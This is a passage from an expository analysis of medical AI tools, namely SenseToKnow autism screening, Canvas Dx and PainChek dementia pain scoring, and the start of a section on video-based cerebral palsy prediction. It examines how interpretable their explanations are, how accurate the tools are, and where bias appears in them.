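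Doctors in the United States usually screen toddlers for autism with a questionnaire for parents, the M-CHAT-R/F. It performs worse in ordinary clinics than in research settings. Guthrie and colleagues followed more than 25,000 children and found that it identified only 39 per cent of those with autism. *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an app that observes the child directly could do better.

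### From films to 23 features

The toddler sits on a parent's lap about 60 centimetres from an iPad and watches short films. Two of them show something social, such as a person, on one side of the screen and something nonsocial, such as a toy, on the other. In another, two people talk to each other from opposite sides of the screen. An examiner standing behind the child calls their name three times. The child then pops moving bubbles with a finger. The session takes about ten minutes.

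The camera records 30 frames a second. Software finds the child's face, with some help from human annotators, and places 49 landmarks on it in every frame. It also estimates where the head is pointing and where the child is looking. It doesn't translate the landmarks into action units, but measures how much and how irregularly they move. The result is 19 features from the video and four from the game:

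| Group | Number of features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Facing forward | 2 | Share of time facing the screen, eyes open and head fairly still |
| Gaze | 3 | Time on the social side; how tightly the gaze clusters; how well it follows the conversation |
| Face | 4 | Irregularity of mouth and eyebrow movements |
| Head | 6 | Rate, acceleration and irregularity of head movements |
| Response to name | 2 | Share of calls answered; delay before turning |
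| Blinking | 2 | Blink rate |
| Bubble game | 4 | Bubbles popped per touch; spread of aiming errors; length and force of touches |

The features for facing forward, face, head and blinking come in pairs, one for social films and one for nonsocial films.

Parents can time a child's response to their name from the video, but they can't check "eyebrow complexity" by watching, because it measures how unpredictable eyebrow movement is over several time scales. Geraldine Dawson, who leads the project, says in Duke Today's *Detecting Autism Early* (2026) that the computer detects variations in behaviour far more precisely than the human eye. That precision may well make the features useful, but it also means that families have to trust some of them without being able to check them.

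### How boosted trees produce a score

Perochon and colleagues combined the features with XGBoost, a widely used program for building *boosted trees*. The program starts with the same guess for every child and builds a small decision tree to correct it. A tree might test whether the child faced the screen less than 70 per cent of the time and then, depending on the result, whether the child took more than two seconds to respond to their name. Each path through the tree ends in a number that raises or lowers the score. Each later tree corrects the errors that remain after the trees before it. The program scales every correction down, here to 15 per cent, to limit the influence of any single tree. The sum of the corrections gives the model's output.

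Unlike the independent trees in BU-NKU's random forest, each boosted tree makes sense only as a correction to the earlier ones.

Each SenseToKnow model has 100 decision trees, each at most three questions deep. The researchers repeated the training 1,000 times, shuffling the children each time, and tested each child only on models that had not learned from that child's data. The final score is the proportion of the 1,000 runs that classified the child as autistic. Retracing one child's score by hand would mean going through 100,000 trees and answering up to 300,000 questions.

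Every one of those questions is about a named feature, and most of the features are easy to understand, but the model that combines them is still a black box. A child's delay in responding to their name may appear in dozens of trees, with different cut-offs and after different earlier questions, so its effect depends on the child's other behaviour. In the fall-risk formula, a slowness of 0.5 added 0.5 to anyone's score, whereas here a three-second delay might raise one toddler's score a lot and leave another's unchanged. A clinician can't rule out that a slower response lowers the score for some children.

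If a child refuses to play the game, the program enters an impossible value for the missing measurements, and the trees can use the gap itself as evidence. On average, missing values accounted for 5.2 per cent of the contributions to the predictions, with wide variation between children. The app also computes a quality score for each session, which clinics could use to decide whether to repeat it. Repeating low-quality sessions seems worthwhile, because the app wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 neurotypical children whose sessions scored below 75 per cent.

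The 1,000 runs also provide a measure of confidence. The researchers call a result conclusive if at least 80 per cent of the runs agree. This agreement measures how much a child's result depends on which other children the model learned from, not how likely the result is to be right. Of the 377 autistic and neurotypical children, 311 had conclusive results, and 37 of those results were wrong.

### Shapley values and what the bars leave out

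Perochon and colleagues used SHAP, a method based on *Shapley values*, to explain individual scores. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among the players who earned them together. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a child and its output when every feature has a baseline value.

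Features can be added to the model one at a time, in any order. Each time, the output changes by some amount. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change it causes, taken over all possible orders:

Shapley value of A = average over all orders of (output with A and the features before it − output with only the features before it)

Suppose a model has two features. Feature A is how little the child faced the screen, and feature B is how slowly the child responded to their name. The model's output is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.70 with both.

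If A comes first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30, a change of 0.20. If it comes second, it raises the output from 0.20 to 0.70, a change of 0.50. The average is 0.35. For B, the two changes are 0.10 and 0.40, which average 0.25. The two averages add up to 0.60, the difference between the output with both A and B (0.70) and the output with neither (0.10). This additivity is the method's main attraction, because it leaves no part of that difference unassigned.

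A clinician would see a bar of 0.35 for A and one of 0.25 for B. But A alone adds only 0.20 and B alone only 0.10. The remaining 0.30 of the 0.60 total is the *interaction*, which appears only when both behaviours occur together. The Shapley calculation adds half of it to each feature's bar without marking it as shared.

A different model could produce the same bars with no interaction between the features. Let its output be 0.10 with neither feature, 0.45 with A, 0.35 with B and 0.70 with both. A then always adds 0.35 and B always adds 0.25, whichever comes first. Suppose the child was slow to respond only because a lorry was passing, so B should have had its baseline value. Correcting B lowers the output from 0.70 to 0.45 in this model, but to 0.30 in the first. A clinician who subtracts the bar for B would get 0.45 either way, which is 0.15 too high for the first model, and the bars don't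 show which model is in use.

Perochon and colleagues used an extension of SHAP that separates interactions between features from the effects of features acting alone. In SenseToKnow, interactions made up 35.4 per cent of the contributions and features acting alone made up 64.6 per cent. In the two-feature example, interactions made up half. A report could show interactions separately, but 23 features form 253 pairs, and few clinicians would want to read them all.

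The researchers also divided each child's values by their total size, to compare values from different training runs. In the example, 0.35 and 0.25 become 58 and 42 per cent. Contributions of 0.035 and 0.025 would give the same bars, although they would barely move the score. The sample reports print the confidence score next to the bars, which restores some of the lost information about the size of the contributions.

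No single feature dominated the model. Facing forward during social films had the largest average share of importance, at 11.2 per cent, followed by time spent looking at the social side (11.1 per cent) and the delay in responding to a name (7.1 per cent). With equal shares, each of the 23 features would have had 4.3 per cent.

The 2023 article presents this analysis under the headings "Model interpretability" and "Individualized interpretability", but by the working definitions it is a post-hoc explanation. The bars don't let a reader follow how the trees reached the score, and the article describes SHAP as something people use to shed light on "black box" algorithms. The bars are faithful in that they add up to the output, but they don't show how the features combine. The study did not test faithfulness by changing a child's features and checking whether the score moved as the bars implied.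 Researchers have since applied this kind of test to heatmaps of infant movement.

Perochon and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use the bars to choose which behaviours to target in therapy. But the bars, like the weights in the fall-risk formula, reflect associations, so they can't show that changing a behaviour would help the child.

### Accuracy in the clinic and at home

The 475 children were between 17 and 36 months old and attended four Duke clinics for routine check-ups between 2018 and 2020. Forty-nine turned out to be autistic, 98 had a developmental or language delay without autism, and the researchers considered the other 328 neurotypical.

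The headline figures leave out the 98 children with delays. The app distinguished the 49 autistic children from the 328 neurotypical ones with an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 87.8 per cent and a specificity of 80.8 per cent. When the researchers included the children with delays, the AUC was 0.86 and the sensitivity 81.6 per cent, with almost the same specificity. The second set of figures is closer to what a clinic would see, because clinics also screen children with delays.

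The labels are also uncertain. Psychologists who had not seen the app's results examined children if their questionnaire was positive or their parents or doctor had concerns. Most of the others counted as neurotypical if their health records contained no relevant diagnosis up to the age of four. An undiagnosed autistic child in this group would therefore count as a false alarm if the app flagged them.

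The app flagged 106 of the 377 children, and 43 of those were autistic. This gives a *positive predictive value*, the chance that a flagged child has the condition, of 40.6 per cent. But 13 per cent of the children in the study were autistic, and for a population where the rate is about 2 per cent, Perochon and colleagues calculate a positive predictive value of 8.8 per cent. About ten out of eleven flagged children would then not be autistic. *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* (Patel, Jerskey and colleagues, 2025) gives a later, higher estimate of the rate, about 1 in 31 American children, which would raise the positive predictive value to roughly 13 per cent.

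The article compares the app's 40.6 per cent with 14.6 per cent for the questionnaire in the large study by Guthrie and colleagues. That comparison isn't fair, because the questionnaire's figures imply that only about 2 per cent of the children in that study were autistic. At a similar rate of autism, the app's figure is 8.8 per cent, which is lower than the questionnaire's. The app finds many more of the autistic children, but it also raises more false alarms.

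A model that used fewer features did nearly as well:

| Features used | AUC | Approximate 95% interval | Sensitivity | False alarms among 328 neurotypical children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 0.899 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 87.8% | 63 |
| Head movements (6) | 0.864 | 0.80 to 0.93 | 87.8% | 84 |
| Facing forward (2) | 0.838 | 0.77 to 0.91 | 87.8% | 112 |

These intervals are wider than the published ones. The article gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.87 to 0.93 for the full model, but the formula it cites produces a standard error of 0.030 for groups of this size. The published interval therefore extends only one standard error on either side of the estimate, which makes it about half as wide as it should be.

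The intervals overlap considerably. Since all three models assessed the same children, overlap alone can't show whether the full model is better, and the article reports no direct test of the difference. The extra features probably help, since adding them to head movements removed 21 false alarms. But the facing-forward model has only two inputs, so its developers could draw the entire model as a coloured map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the score. Anyone could then look up the score for any possible child, even though boosted trees had produced the map.

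Later studies of the full app report better accuracy. In *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers* (Krishnappa Babu, Di Martino and colleagues, 2024), caregivers of 620 toddlers ran the app at home on their own phones and tablets. The AUC was 0.92, with a sensitivity of 83.0 per cent and a specificity of 93.3 per cent. The group's *Large-scale Validation of a Scalable and Portable Behavioral Digital Screening Tool* (2024) covered 1,052 toddlers in clinics and at home and found an AUC of 0.93. The home study's positive predictive value of 84.3 per cent again reflects its sample, in which 30 per cent of the children were autistic. If 2 per cent were autistic, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a value of about 20 per cent, still more than double the earlier figure.

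### False alarms among Black children

In the 2023 study, the app correctly classified 211 of the 255 white neurotypical children as not autistic, a specificity of 82.7 per cent. For Black neurotypical children, it did so for 15 of 28, or 53.6 per cent. With so few Black children in the sample, their true specificity could plausibly be from about 35 to 72 per cent, but the gap between the two groups is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. At the population prevalence of autism, about one in 25 Black children flagged by the app would be autistic.

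Perochon and colleagues report the lower specificity and call for larger studies. But Dawson says in Duke University's *Closing the Gap in Autism Screening and Care Through Interdisciplinary Innovation* that the study did not show a discrepancy in accuracy across racial and ethnic groups. The app caught 10 of the 11 autistic Black children, so that description is fair for sensitivity but not for false alarms.

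The individual explanations would not have revealed the problem. Race is not one of the 23 features, so no bar represents it. The parents of a wrongly flagged Black toddler and those of a wrongly flagged white toddler might both see that their child rarely faced the screen and moved his head a lot, and both reports would look reasonable. If the software had placed landmarks less accurately on darker skin or in poor light, the bars would present the error as the child's behaviour, because SHAP starts from the finished features. As in the ChaLearn contest, only a comparison between groups revealed the gap.

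Explanations could be more useful for finding the cause. For example, if the 13 wrongly flagged Black children had unusually long bars for head movement, the developers would know to check the head tracking first. The article doesn't report such an analysis, and 13 children are very few for one.

### Whether anyone has tested the reports

No published study appears to have tested whether clinicians or parents understand SenseToKnow's reports, or make better decisions with them. The 2023 article includes examples, two of them for children whom the app had misclassified, and a mock-up of the full report, labelled as an illustration without real data. According to Musich's summary in *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers*, caregivers in the home study found the app straightforward to run, but this doesn't show whether they understood its reports.

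The closest research concerns a different tool, a planned system that would predict autism from health records. In *Understanding end-user contexts and identifying design preferences*, Emovon, Driggers-Jones and colleagues (2026) interviewed 8 clinicians and 20 caregivers at Duke clinics about that system. Both groups wanted to know which data had contributed to a prediction. Clinicians preferred a short summary linked to next steps over a detailed account of the model, and asked for scripts to help them explain the system to parents. A chart of 23 bars may be more than clinicians could use in a routine check-up, though nobody has tested this with them.

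The features used in an explanation also need to be stable when a child repeats the session. In *Autism Digital Phenotyping in Preschool- and School-Age Children*, Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) used the app with 149 children aged three to eight. They found that several features differed between autistic and neurotypical children, and reported that the features were stable when a subgroup repeated the session. They did not publish a new figure for screening accuracy.

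The follow-up study, *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children* (Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026), had more mixed results. It included 183 children in the same age range, 94 of whom used the app at least twice, typically a week apart. The researchers measured agreement between sessions using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if repeated measurements of each child agree perfectly and close to 0 if they agree no better than measurements of different children. It was 0.74 for facing forward during social films, 0.43 for time looking at the social side, and only 0.28 for the delay in responding to a name.

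Those last two were the second and third most important features in the 2023 model. A parent could learn one week that her daughter's slow response to her name had raised the score, and find the next week that its bar had shrunk or changed direction. The toddlers in the 2023 study were younger, so the figures may not carry over exactly. But an average based on at most three calls is bound to be erratic, and response to name is one of the features that parents understand best.

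The 2026 study mainly addressed a different doubt, raised by Lord and Wilson in a commentary, that the app might detect developmental differences in general rather than autism. The new sample included children with autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), both or neither. After correction for multiple comparisons, autism was associated with 21 of the 23 features and ADHD with none. This supports the claim that the app measures behaviour linked to autism, although the study tested the features separately, not the combined score.

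Duke University is seeking clearance for SenseToKnow from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Duke describes a trial with 150 autistic and 200 non-autistic children, all of whom get an expert assessment, which would remove the main weakness in the 2023 labels. CenterWatch's *SenseToKnow Autism Screening Device Validation Study* listed the trial as still recruiting in March 2026. Duke also plans a human factors study, which examines how people use a device. This study could be the first test of the reports if participants have to interpret the bars.

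### Canvas Dx: people watch the video

Canvas Dx, made by the American company Cognoa, uses people instead of computer vision to analyse video. The FDA authorised it in 2021 as an aid to diagnosing autism in children aged 18 to 72 months who show signs of developmental delay. A parent answers 18 or 21 questions, depending on the child's age, and uploads two home videos. Trained analysts with at least five years' experience of working with autistic children watch the videos and answer 28 or 33 set questions about behaviour such as speech, social interaction and repetitive movements. The child's clinician answers another 13 to 15. Boosted trees then combine all the answers.

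No software measures the child's face or gaze here, so people judge what SenseToKnow computes with landmarks and entropy formulas. A clinician can read a question, such as whether the child makes eye contact, watch the video and disagree with the answer. But how the trees weigh the answers is as hard to follow as in SenseToKnow. In *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (2025), which Cognoa funded, the clinician's screen showed the videos and the parent's and clinician's answers, but apparently not the analysts'.

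Canvas Dx returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate", and at first most results were indeterminate. In the original trial, it gave a definite result for only 31.8 per cent of 425 children. Ponzo, May and colleagues (2023), in *App Characteristics and Accuracy Metrics of Available Digital Biomarkers for Autism*, counted the indeterminate results as errors and calculated an accuracy of 28 per cent. That is a harsh way to score a device designed to give no definite result when the evidence is weak, but leaving out the indeterminate results makes it look more accurate than it is.

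Cognoa has since changed the thresholds. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised products, summarises the latest figures, which come from Salomon and colleagues' analysis of the product's routine use in 254 children. Sixty-three per cent of the children got a definite result. Positive results were right 92.4 per cent of the time and negative ones 97.6 per cent. *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* reports from the same analysis that sensitivity was 99.1 per cent and specificity 81.6 per cent among children with a definite result. These percentages are consistent with 150 correct results, 10 wrong ones and 94 children without a definite result. They can't be compared directly with SenseToKnow's, because a developmental concern had already brought these children to a doctor.

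The Cognoa-funded study also shows that an earlier version of the device gave no result to most children without an autism diagnosis. Among 80 children, it gave a result to 40 of the 48 whom clinicians diagnosed with autism, but to only 2 of the 32 whom they did not. All 42 results agreed with the diagnosis, but this evidence is weakened because the clinicians saw the device's result before making their diagnoses, and it could have influenced them.

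That version came without any report explaining its result. Cognoa has since added software that matches the collected answers to the official diagnostic criteria for autism and writes a detailed report. This could help a clinician justify a diagnosis, in the sense of ISO/IEC's distinction between a justification and a rationale. But a match with the criteria doesn't show how the trees weighted the answers, or what was missing when they produced no result.

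## Pain scoring from the face in dementia: PainChek

PainChek is an Australian smartphone app that scores pain in people with dementia who cannot reliably say whether they are in pain. Software analyses the face, and a caregiver reports everything else. Canvas Dx also divides the work between people and software, but it combines the answers with boosted trees, while PainChek adds them up. Nursing homes use PainChek widely. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* (2026) draws on 2,125,022 PainChek assessments of 89,230 residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

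### Forty-two yes-or-no items

The caregiver points the camera at the resident's face for three seconds, and the software records whether each of nine action units is present. The caregiver then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about the resident's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each action unit present and each "yes" adds one point, so the total runs from 0 to 42. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain, and 16 or more severe pain.

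In *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System*, Atee, Hoti and Hughes (2018) explain that they chose yes-or-no items because carers find it hard to judge whether a behaviour is mild, moderate or severe. All three invented the app and hold shares in the company.

The following example is invented, but its items come from the full list in Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021), *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*. A caregiver has just helped a resident from her bed to a chair.

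| Domain | Items available | Items present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face (camera) | 9 | Brow lowering, tightened eyelids, closed eyes | 3 |
| Voice | 9 | Groaning, sighing | 2 |
| Movement | 7 | Restlessness, guarding a body part | 2 |
| Behaviour | 7 | Distress | 1 |
| Activity | 4 | Resisting care, prolonged resting | 2 |
| Body | 6 | Painful medical condition | 1 |
| Total | 42 | | 11 |

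The resident has mild pain according to the app, one point short of moderate.

This part of the system is as interpretable as the fall-risk formula. Each item adds one point regardless of the other answers, so nobody needs Shapley values to divide up the total. Anyone can also work out the rule's consequences in advance. The face can contribute at most nine points, so a resident whose pain shows only in her face cannot score above "mild". A painful medical condition also adds a point even on days when it doesn't hurt.

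Atee, Hoti and Hughes mention a "built-in AI algorithm" for the three facial points but don't explain how it decides that a brow is lowered. The caregiver can compare the result with the resident's face, and the app has a manual mode for filling in the facial items. But this comparison is harder than checking whether a skeleton fits a body. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (Prkachin and Hammal, 2021) reports that people need about 100 hours to learn to code action units and usually need slow motion to do it. A caregiver would notice if the app reported closed eyes on a resident whose eyes were open, but might well miss a mistake about tightened eyelids.

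The list of items is perfectly faithful to the total, but it can still be wrong about the resident.

### What one wrong item does

If the software also reported parted lips while the resident's mouth was closed, her total would rise from 11 to 12 and her pain level from mild to moderate. A nurse might then give her a stronger painkiller.

A false detection adds one point to the total, and a missed movement takes one away. A false detection changes the pain level only when the correct total is 6, 11 or 15, and a miss changes it only when the correct total is 7, 12 or 16. At 9, even two errors in the same direction leave the resident in the mild range. If the software misses one movement and falsely detects another, the total is still correct, although two of the items are scored wrongly.

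PainChek's validation studies mostly compare total scores or pain levels with those from another scale, which doesn't show how often each facial item is wrong. Even if each of the nine items were wrong only 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 61 per cent of scans would contain at least one error.

Other software has made far more errors. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* (Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) tested a commercial program, FaceReader 7, on 400 clips of 40 healthy adults during painful heat. The program found only about a third of the action units that human coders had recorded, and only 43 per cent of its detections matched theirs. It found 63 per cent of brow lowering but only 36 per cent of eyelid tightening. Its detections were less precise for the older group, whose average age was only 52.

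These figures don't apply directly to PainChek, which has its own detector, and newer detectors are better. FaceReader's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.32. *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology* (2026) reports 0.77 for a recent system in critically ill patients. Even at 0.77, wrongly scored items would be common enough to matter when the total is near a cut-off.

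### Action units and pain

The Facial Action Coding System has 44 action units, each produced by one muscle or a few. Prkachin and Hammal summarise a review of 37 studies in which a small set of action units reliably distinguished pain from no pain: lowering the brows, tightening the muscles around the eyes, wrinkling the nose or raising the upper lip, and opening the mouth. In studies of clinical pain, closing the eyes also distinguished the two. People with and without cognitive impairment showed the same pattern.

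PainChek's nine items cover this set and add two more, a horizontal stretch of the mouth and a pull at the corner of the lips. The pull at the corner of the lips is also the main movement in a smile, and Prkachin and Hammal think it probably reflects something other than pain. Raised cheeks, another PainChek item, are also part of a happy smile. A resident who smiles at her caregiver could score two pain points, or three if her lips part. Readers can spot this problem from the list of items. If a network went straight from video to a pain score, testers would have to think of filming people who smile to find it.

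*Faces of Pain in Dementia* (Atee, Hoti and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of these items in everyday care. It covers 22,194 PainChek assessments of 3,144 people with dementia, made by 389 staff from 34 Australian care homes and two national programmes. For six of the nine movements, the table shows how often the software detected the movement and how many more points caregivers gave on the other 33 items when it did.

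| Movement | Detected at "no pain" | Detected at "severe pain" | Extra non-facial points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyelid tightening | 10.7% | 48.6% | 1.4 |
| Eye closing | 15.3% | 42.9% | 0.7 |
| Cheek raising | 21.3% | 42.1% | 0.4 |
| Brow lowering | 9.5% | 41.4% | 1.3 |
| Lip-corner pull | 14.1% | 32.8% | 0.5 |
| Horizontal mouth stretch | 1.7% | 21.2% | 2.9 |

The two middle columns are partly circular because the pain levels come from PainChek's own total, and every detected facial movement adds to that total. The last column avoids this by leaving out the face, but it still compares one part of PainChek with another. The same caregiver usually scanned the face first and may have answered the questions with the result in mind. The study had no separate measure of pain, as the review *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* (2025) also indicates.

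Each facial movement adds one point to the total, but the differences between the movements suggest that equal weighting is crude. A horizontal mouth stretch was associated with almost three extra points on the other items, and cheek raising with less than half a point. Weighting the movements differently would make the total only slightly harder to follow.

The face also contributes less to the score than the app's marketing as an AI tool might suggest. On average, it supplied 1.16 points, while the caregiver's answers supplied 3.79, more than three-quarters of the average total.

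Those answers can be biased. In a 2023 Canadian assessment of the app, Brett and Severn describe a study in which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents had lower total scores than other residents, but not lower facial scores. They suggest that caregivers may have been biased or lacked culturally specific training. A facial score averaging about one point may also be too coarse to show a difference. Either way, the researchers could narrow down where the gap arose because the app records each domain separately, which they could not have done with a single score like SenseToKnow's.

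### Whether readable features capture enough

Gomutbutra, Kittisares and colleagues (2022) had much less success with action units in a study in Thailand, *Classification of elderly pain severity from automated video clip facial action unit analysis*. They filmed 255 older people with chronic pain for ten seconds each, measured 18 action units with the free software OpenFace, and used several kinds of model to sort the patients into mild, moderate and severe pain. Most patients had rated their own pain, and 23.5 per cent had dementia. The best model used ten action units and the patient's gender and was right 58 per cent of the time. The best model using only the action units that earlier research had linked to pain was right 50 per cent of the time.

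The 58 per cent figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had balanced the three groups artificially. The published breakdown shows that the model recognised about 87 per cent of mild cases, 23 per cent of moderate ones and 55 per cent of severe ones. In the real mix of patients, its accuracy would be roughly 44 per cent. About 55 per cent of the patients had moderate pain, so labelling everyone "moderate" would have nearly matched the reported 58 per cent.

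The study didn't compare action units with a pixel-based network on the same patients, so its results don't show that action units leave out too much or that a network should use the pixels instead. OpenFace was trained mostly on young, white faces, and Gomutbutra and colleagues think that Thai patients may show less pain in front of others. People also use rating scales differently, so two patients who both say "8" may not feel the same pain.

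Some of the limitation probably comes from the face itself. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, reports that human coders agree very well on action units in this group (0.94), but that their results correlate only 0.12 to 0.46 with the measures used to test validity. Better software can't detect pain that doesn't show in the face, so PainChek's designers added 33 non-facial items that are easier to interpret. This seems sensible, but the app still depends on a caregiver's judgement.

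### The US validation study

PainChek's main American study took place in five nursing homes, four in Iowa and one in New York. It enrolled 104 residents with moderate to severe dementia who couldn't reliably report pain, and the analysis included 103. At each visit, one rater used PainChek while another independently used the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer scores six kinds of sign, such as vocalisation and facial expression, from 0 to 3. They assessed each resident at rest and after movement. PainChek reports how often the app gave the same pain level as the Abbey rater:

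| Abbey level | Agreement | 95% interval | Target | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 92.6% | 88.7 to 96.8% | Lower limit above 85% | Yes |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0 to 76.1% | Lower limit above 73% | No |
| Moderate | 75% | 65.4 to 86.8% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7 to 100% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |

The targets for moderate and severe pain were easier to meet, because only the estimate had to exceed 73 per cent. Both results would have failed under the rule for mild pain.

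The 83.3 per cent for severe pain is also a poor guide to how far to trust a "severe" result. Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, report a predictive value of 38.3 per cent for such a result, so most people the app rates as in severe pain would not be rated that way on the Abbey scale. They attribute the low value to the small number of severe cases. Two of the five authors work for PainChek.

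On repeated assessments, PainChek's scores were more consistent than the Abbey scale's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.73 compared with 0.59. But the app gave the same pain level only 66.7 per cent of the time, and only a quarter of the severe results were severe again on the repeat assessment. Some residents' pain may have changed between assessments. A nurse who sees a resident go from "moderate" to "mild" after a painkiller still can't be confident that the drug worked.

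### What agreement with another scale can prove

Agreement with the Abbey scale is evidence that PainChek can stand in for it, but weaker evidence that either one measures pain. Both raters watch the same resident at the same moment for similar signs. Both will probably miss pain in a resident who sits still and silent, and both may mistake fear for pain. Prkachin and Hammal warn that many people in pain show no sign of it, so a low score shouldn't rule pain out. The developers also chose PainChek's cut-offs to match the Abbey levels in an earlier group of residents, which accounts for some of the agreement.

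The proportion of patients judged to be in pain can depend heavily on a scale's cut-offs. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, assessed 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals. At rest, PainChek scores correlated well with Abbey scores (0.76) and less well with those of PAINAD, another observational scale (0.53). But 43 per cent of patients had pain according to the Abbey scale and 40 per cent according to PAINAD, while only 14 per cent of PainChek ratings indicated any pain. Part of the gap may arise because six of PainChek's items require knowledge of the patient's past week, which hospital staff may not have, and an unnoticed behaviour can only lower an additive score.

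Agreement between two PainChek users also needs careful interpretation. In London, they chose the same pain level for 78.3 per cent of patients at rest. But 86 per cent of the ratings were "no pain", so two people assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree about 75 per cent of the time.

Better evidence would come from situations in which pain should change. In the British care home that Babicova and colleagues studied, the average score of 22 residents rose from 5.9 at rest to 7.9 after movement. This rise is consistent with the app detecting pain, although being moved can also be tiring or upsetting. Brett and Severn found no study that tested whether residents get better pain relief when staff use the app.

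### The FDA's conditions

In October 2025, the FDA (2025) authorised PainChek Adult as a prescription device to help trained health professionals assess pain in nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia who can't communicate verbally. The order also created a new category for software of this type and set conditions for it, three of which concern what people can know about the system.

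The manufacturer must document the software's algorithm, inputs and outputs in technical detail. This condition concerns interpretability mainly for the regulator, since the order doesn't require the manufacturer to give nurses the documentation. It also doesn't require an algorithm that a person can follow, so the facial detector could remain a black box.

The manufacturer must also show that the intended users can operate the device and interpret its output correctly after reading only the instructions. This requirement is closer to explainability, and it calls for a test with people, which neither the ChaLearn jury nor the published SenseToKnow studies provided. But a nurse could pass by understanding what "moderate pain" means, without knowing why a particular resident got that result or which facial movements the software had detected.

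Finally, the labelling must describe the clinical tests, the people whose data the developers used and the groups for whom the device may not work as expected. It must also explain the risks of misreading the output and state that the device can't make a diagnosis on its own. This information explains the device's limits but not its individual results. PainChek's guidance, for example, warns that its accuracy for severe pain is uncertain because few residents in the study had severe pain.

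None of the conditions requires the software to list the items behind a score, or anyone to check those items against the resident's face. PainChek's total is easy to follow because its designers chose to add up yes-or-no items. A competitor's software could combine the same kinds of information in a neural network, show the nurse only a pain level, and still meet the conditions if it performed well enough.

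## Cerebral palsy prediction from infant movement: testing heatmaps

Cerebral palsy is a lifelong disorder of movement and posture caused by damage to the developing brain. Doctors usually diagnose it between the ages of one and two, but trained observers can often predict it at about three months from the way the baby moves. Researchers in Trondheim, Norway, have built a system that does this from video. It passes a moving skeleton through 70 neural networks and produces a risk score. Unlike PainChek, it doesn't provide a list of items that a clinician could check. Members of the same group then tried heatmaps as explanations, partly because they read the EU's AI Act as requiring explanations, and measured how faithful and stable the heatmaps were.

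### What trained observers see

Heinz Prechtl and colleagues introduced the General Movements Assessment (GMA) in the 1990s. An observer watches a video, typically a few minutes long, of a baby lying on its back, awake and lightly dressed, with nobody touching or talking to it. Between about 9 and 20 weeks after the due date, the observer looks for fidgety movements. *A Spatio-temporal Attention-based Model for Infant Movement Assessment from Videos* (Nguyen-Thai, Le and colleagues, 2021) describes these as movements of the neck, trunk and limbs in all directions, at moderate speed and with varying acceleration. A baby without them is much more likely to have cerebral palsy. They are easy to miss because they stop and start, move from one joint to another, and often happen while the baby is kicking or waving its arms.

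*Mobile Solutions for Clinical Surveillance and Evaluation in Infancy* describes the GMA as clinical reasoning based on "visual Gestalt perception", or recognising a pattern as a whole. Trained observers agree well. *Very low birth weight infants in China* cites a review in which 90 observers agreed 89 to 93 per cent of the time, though beginners in another study were only moderately reliable. In *Fidgety Movement Classification in Preterm Infants Without Major Structural Brain Abnormalities*, two certified assessors reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

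It is much harder to get a list of reasons from these observers, although itemised scoring sheets exist. *Using the center of pressure movement analysis in evaluating spontaneous movements* describes the Motor Optimality Score, which adds up five sub-scores for features such as posture and the repertoire of movements, for a total between 5 and 28. But *The General Movement Optimality Score-Revised (GMOS-R) with Socioeconomically Stratified Percentile Ranks*, which concerns a similar sheet, warns that attending to details interferes with seeing the whole, so assessors should classify the movements first and fill in the items afterwards. The completed sheet may therefore justify the classification without showing what led the assessor to it.

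In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) observed three clinicians in Trondheim disagreeing about whether a baby showed signs of cerebral palsy. The one who saw signs replayed a ten-second clip, pointing at the screen and making sounds like "huuum?". After the third replay her two colleagues agreed with her, although none of the three had put into words what they saw.

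Developers therefore can't easily check a heatmap against a list of the experts' reasons. They can still check whether it matches the model.

### Seventy networks and a median

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy* (Groos, Adde and colleagues, 2022) used videos of 557 infants at high risk of brain injury, from 13 hospitals in Norway, Belgium, India and the United States. Eighty-four of the children were later diagnosed with cerebral palsy. The researchers used 418 videos to develop the method and kept the other 139, including 21 of children with cerebral palsy, for the final test.

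The software marks 19 keypoints in every frame, from the forehead to the ankles. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *When a baby's small movements have big consequences* (2026), the team trained this tracker by marking the keypoints by hand in 20,000 frames. The software then divides the tracked movements into five-second windows and gives each network the keypoints' positions and velocities and the lengths of the body segments.

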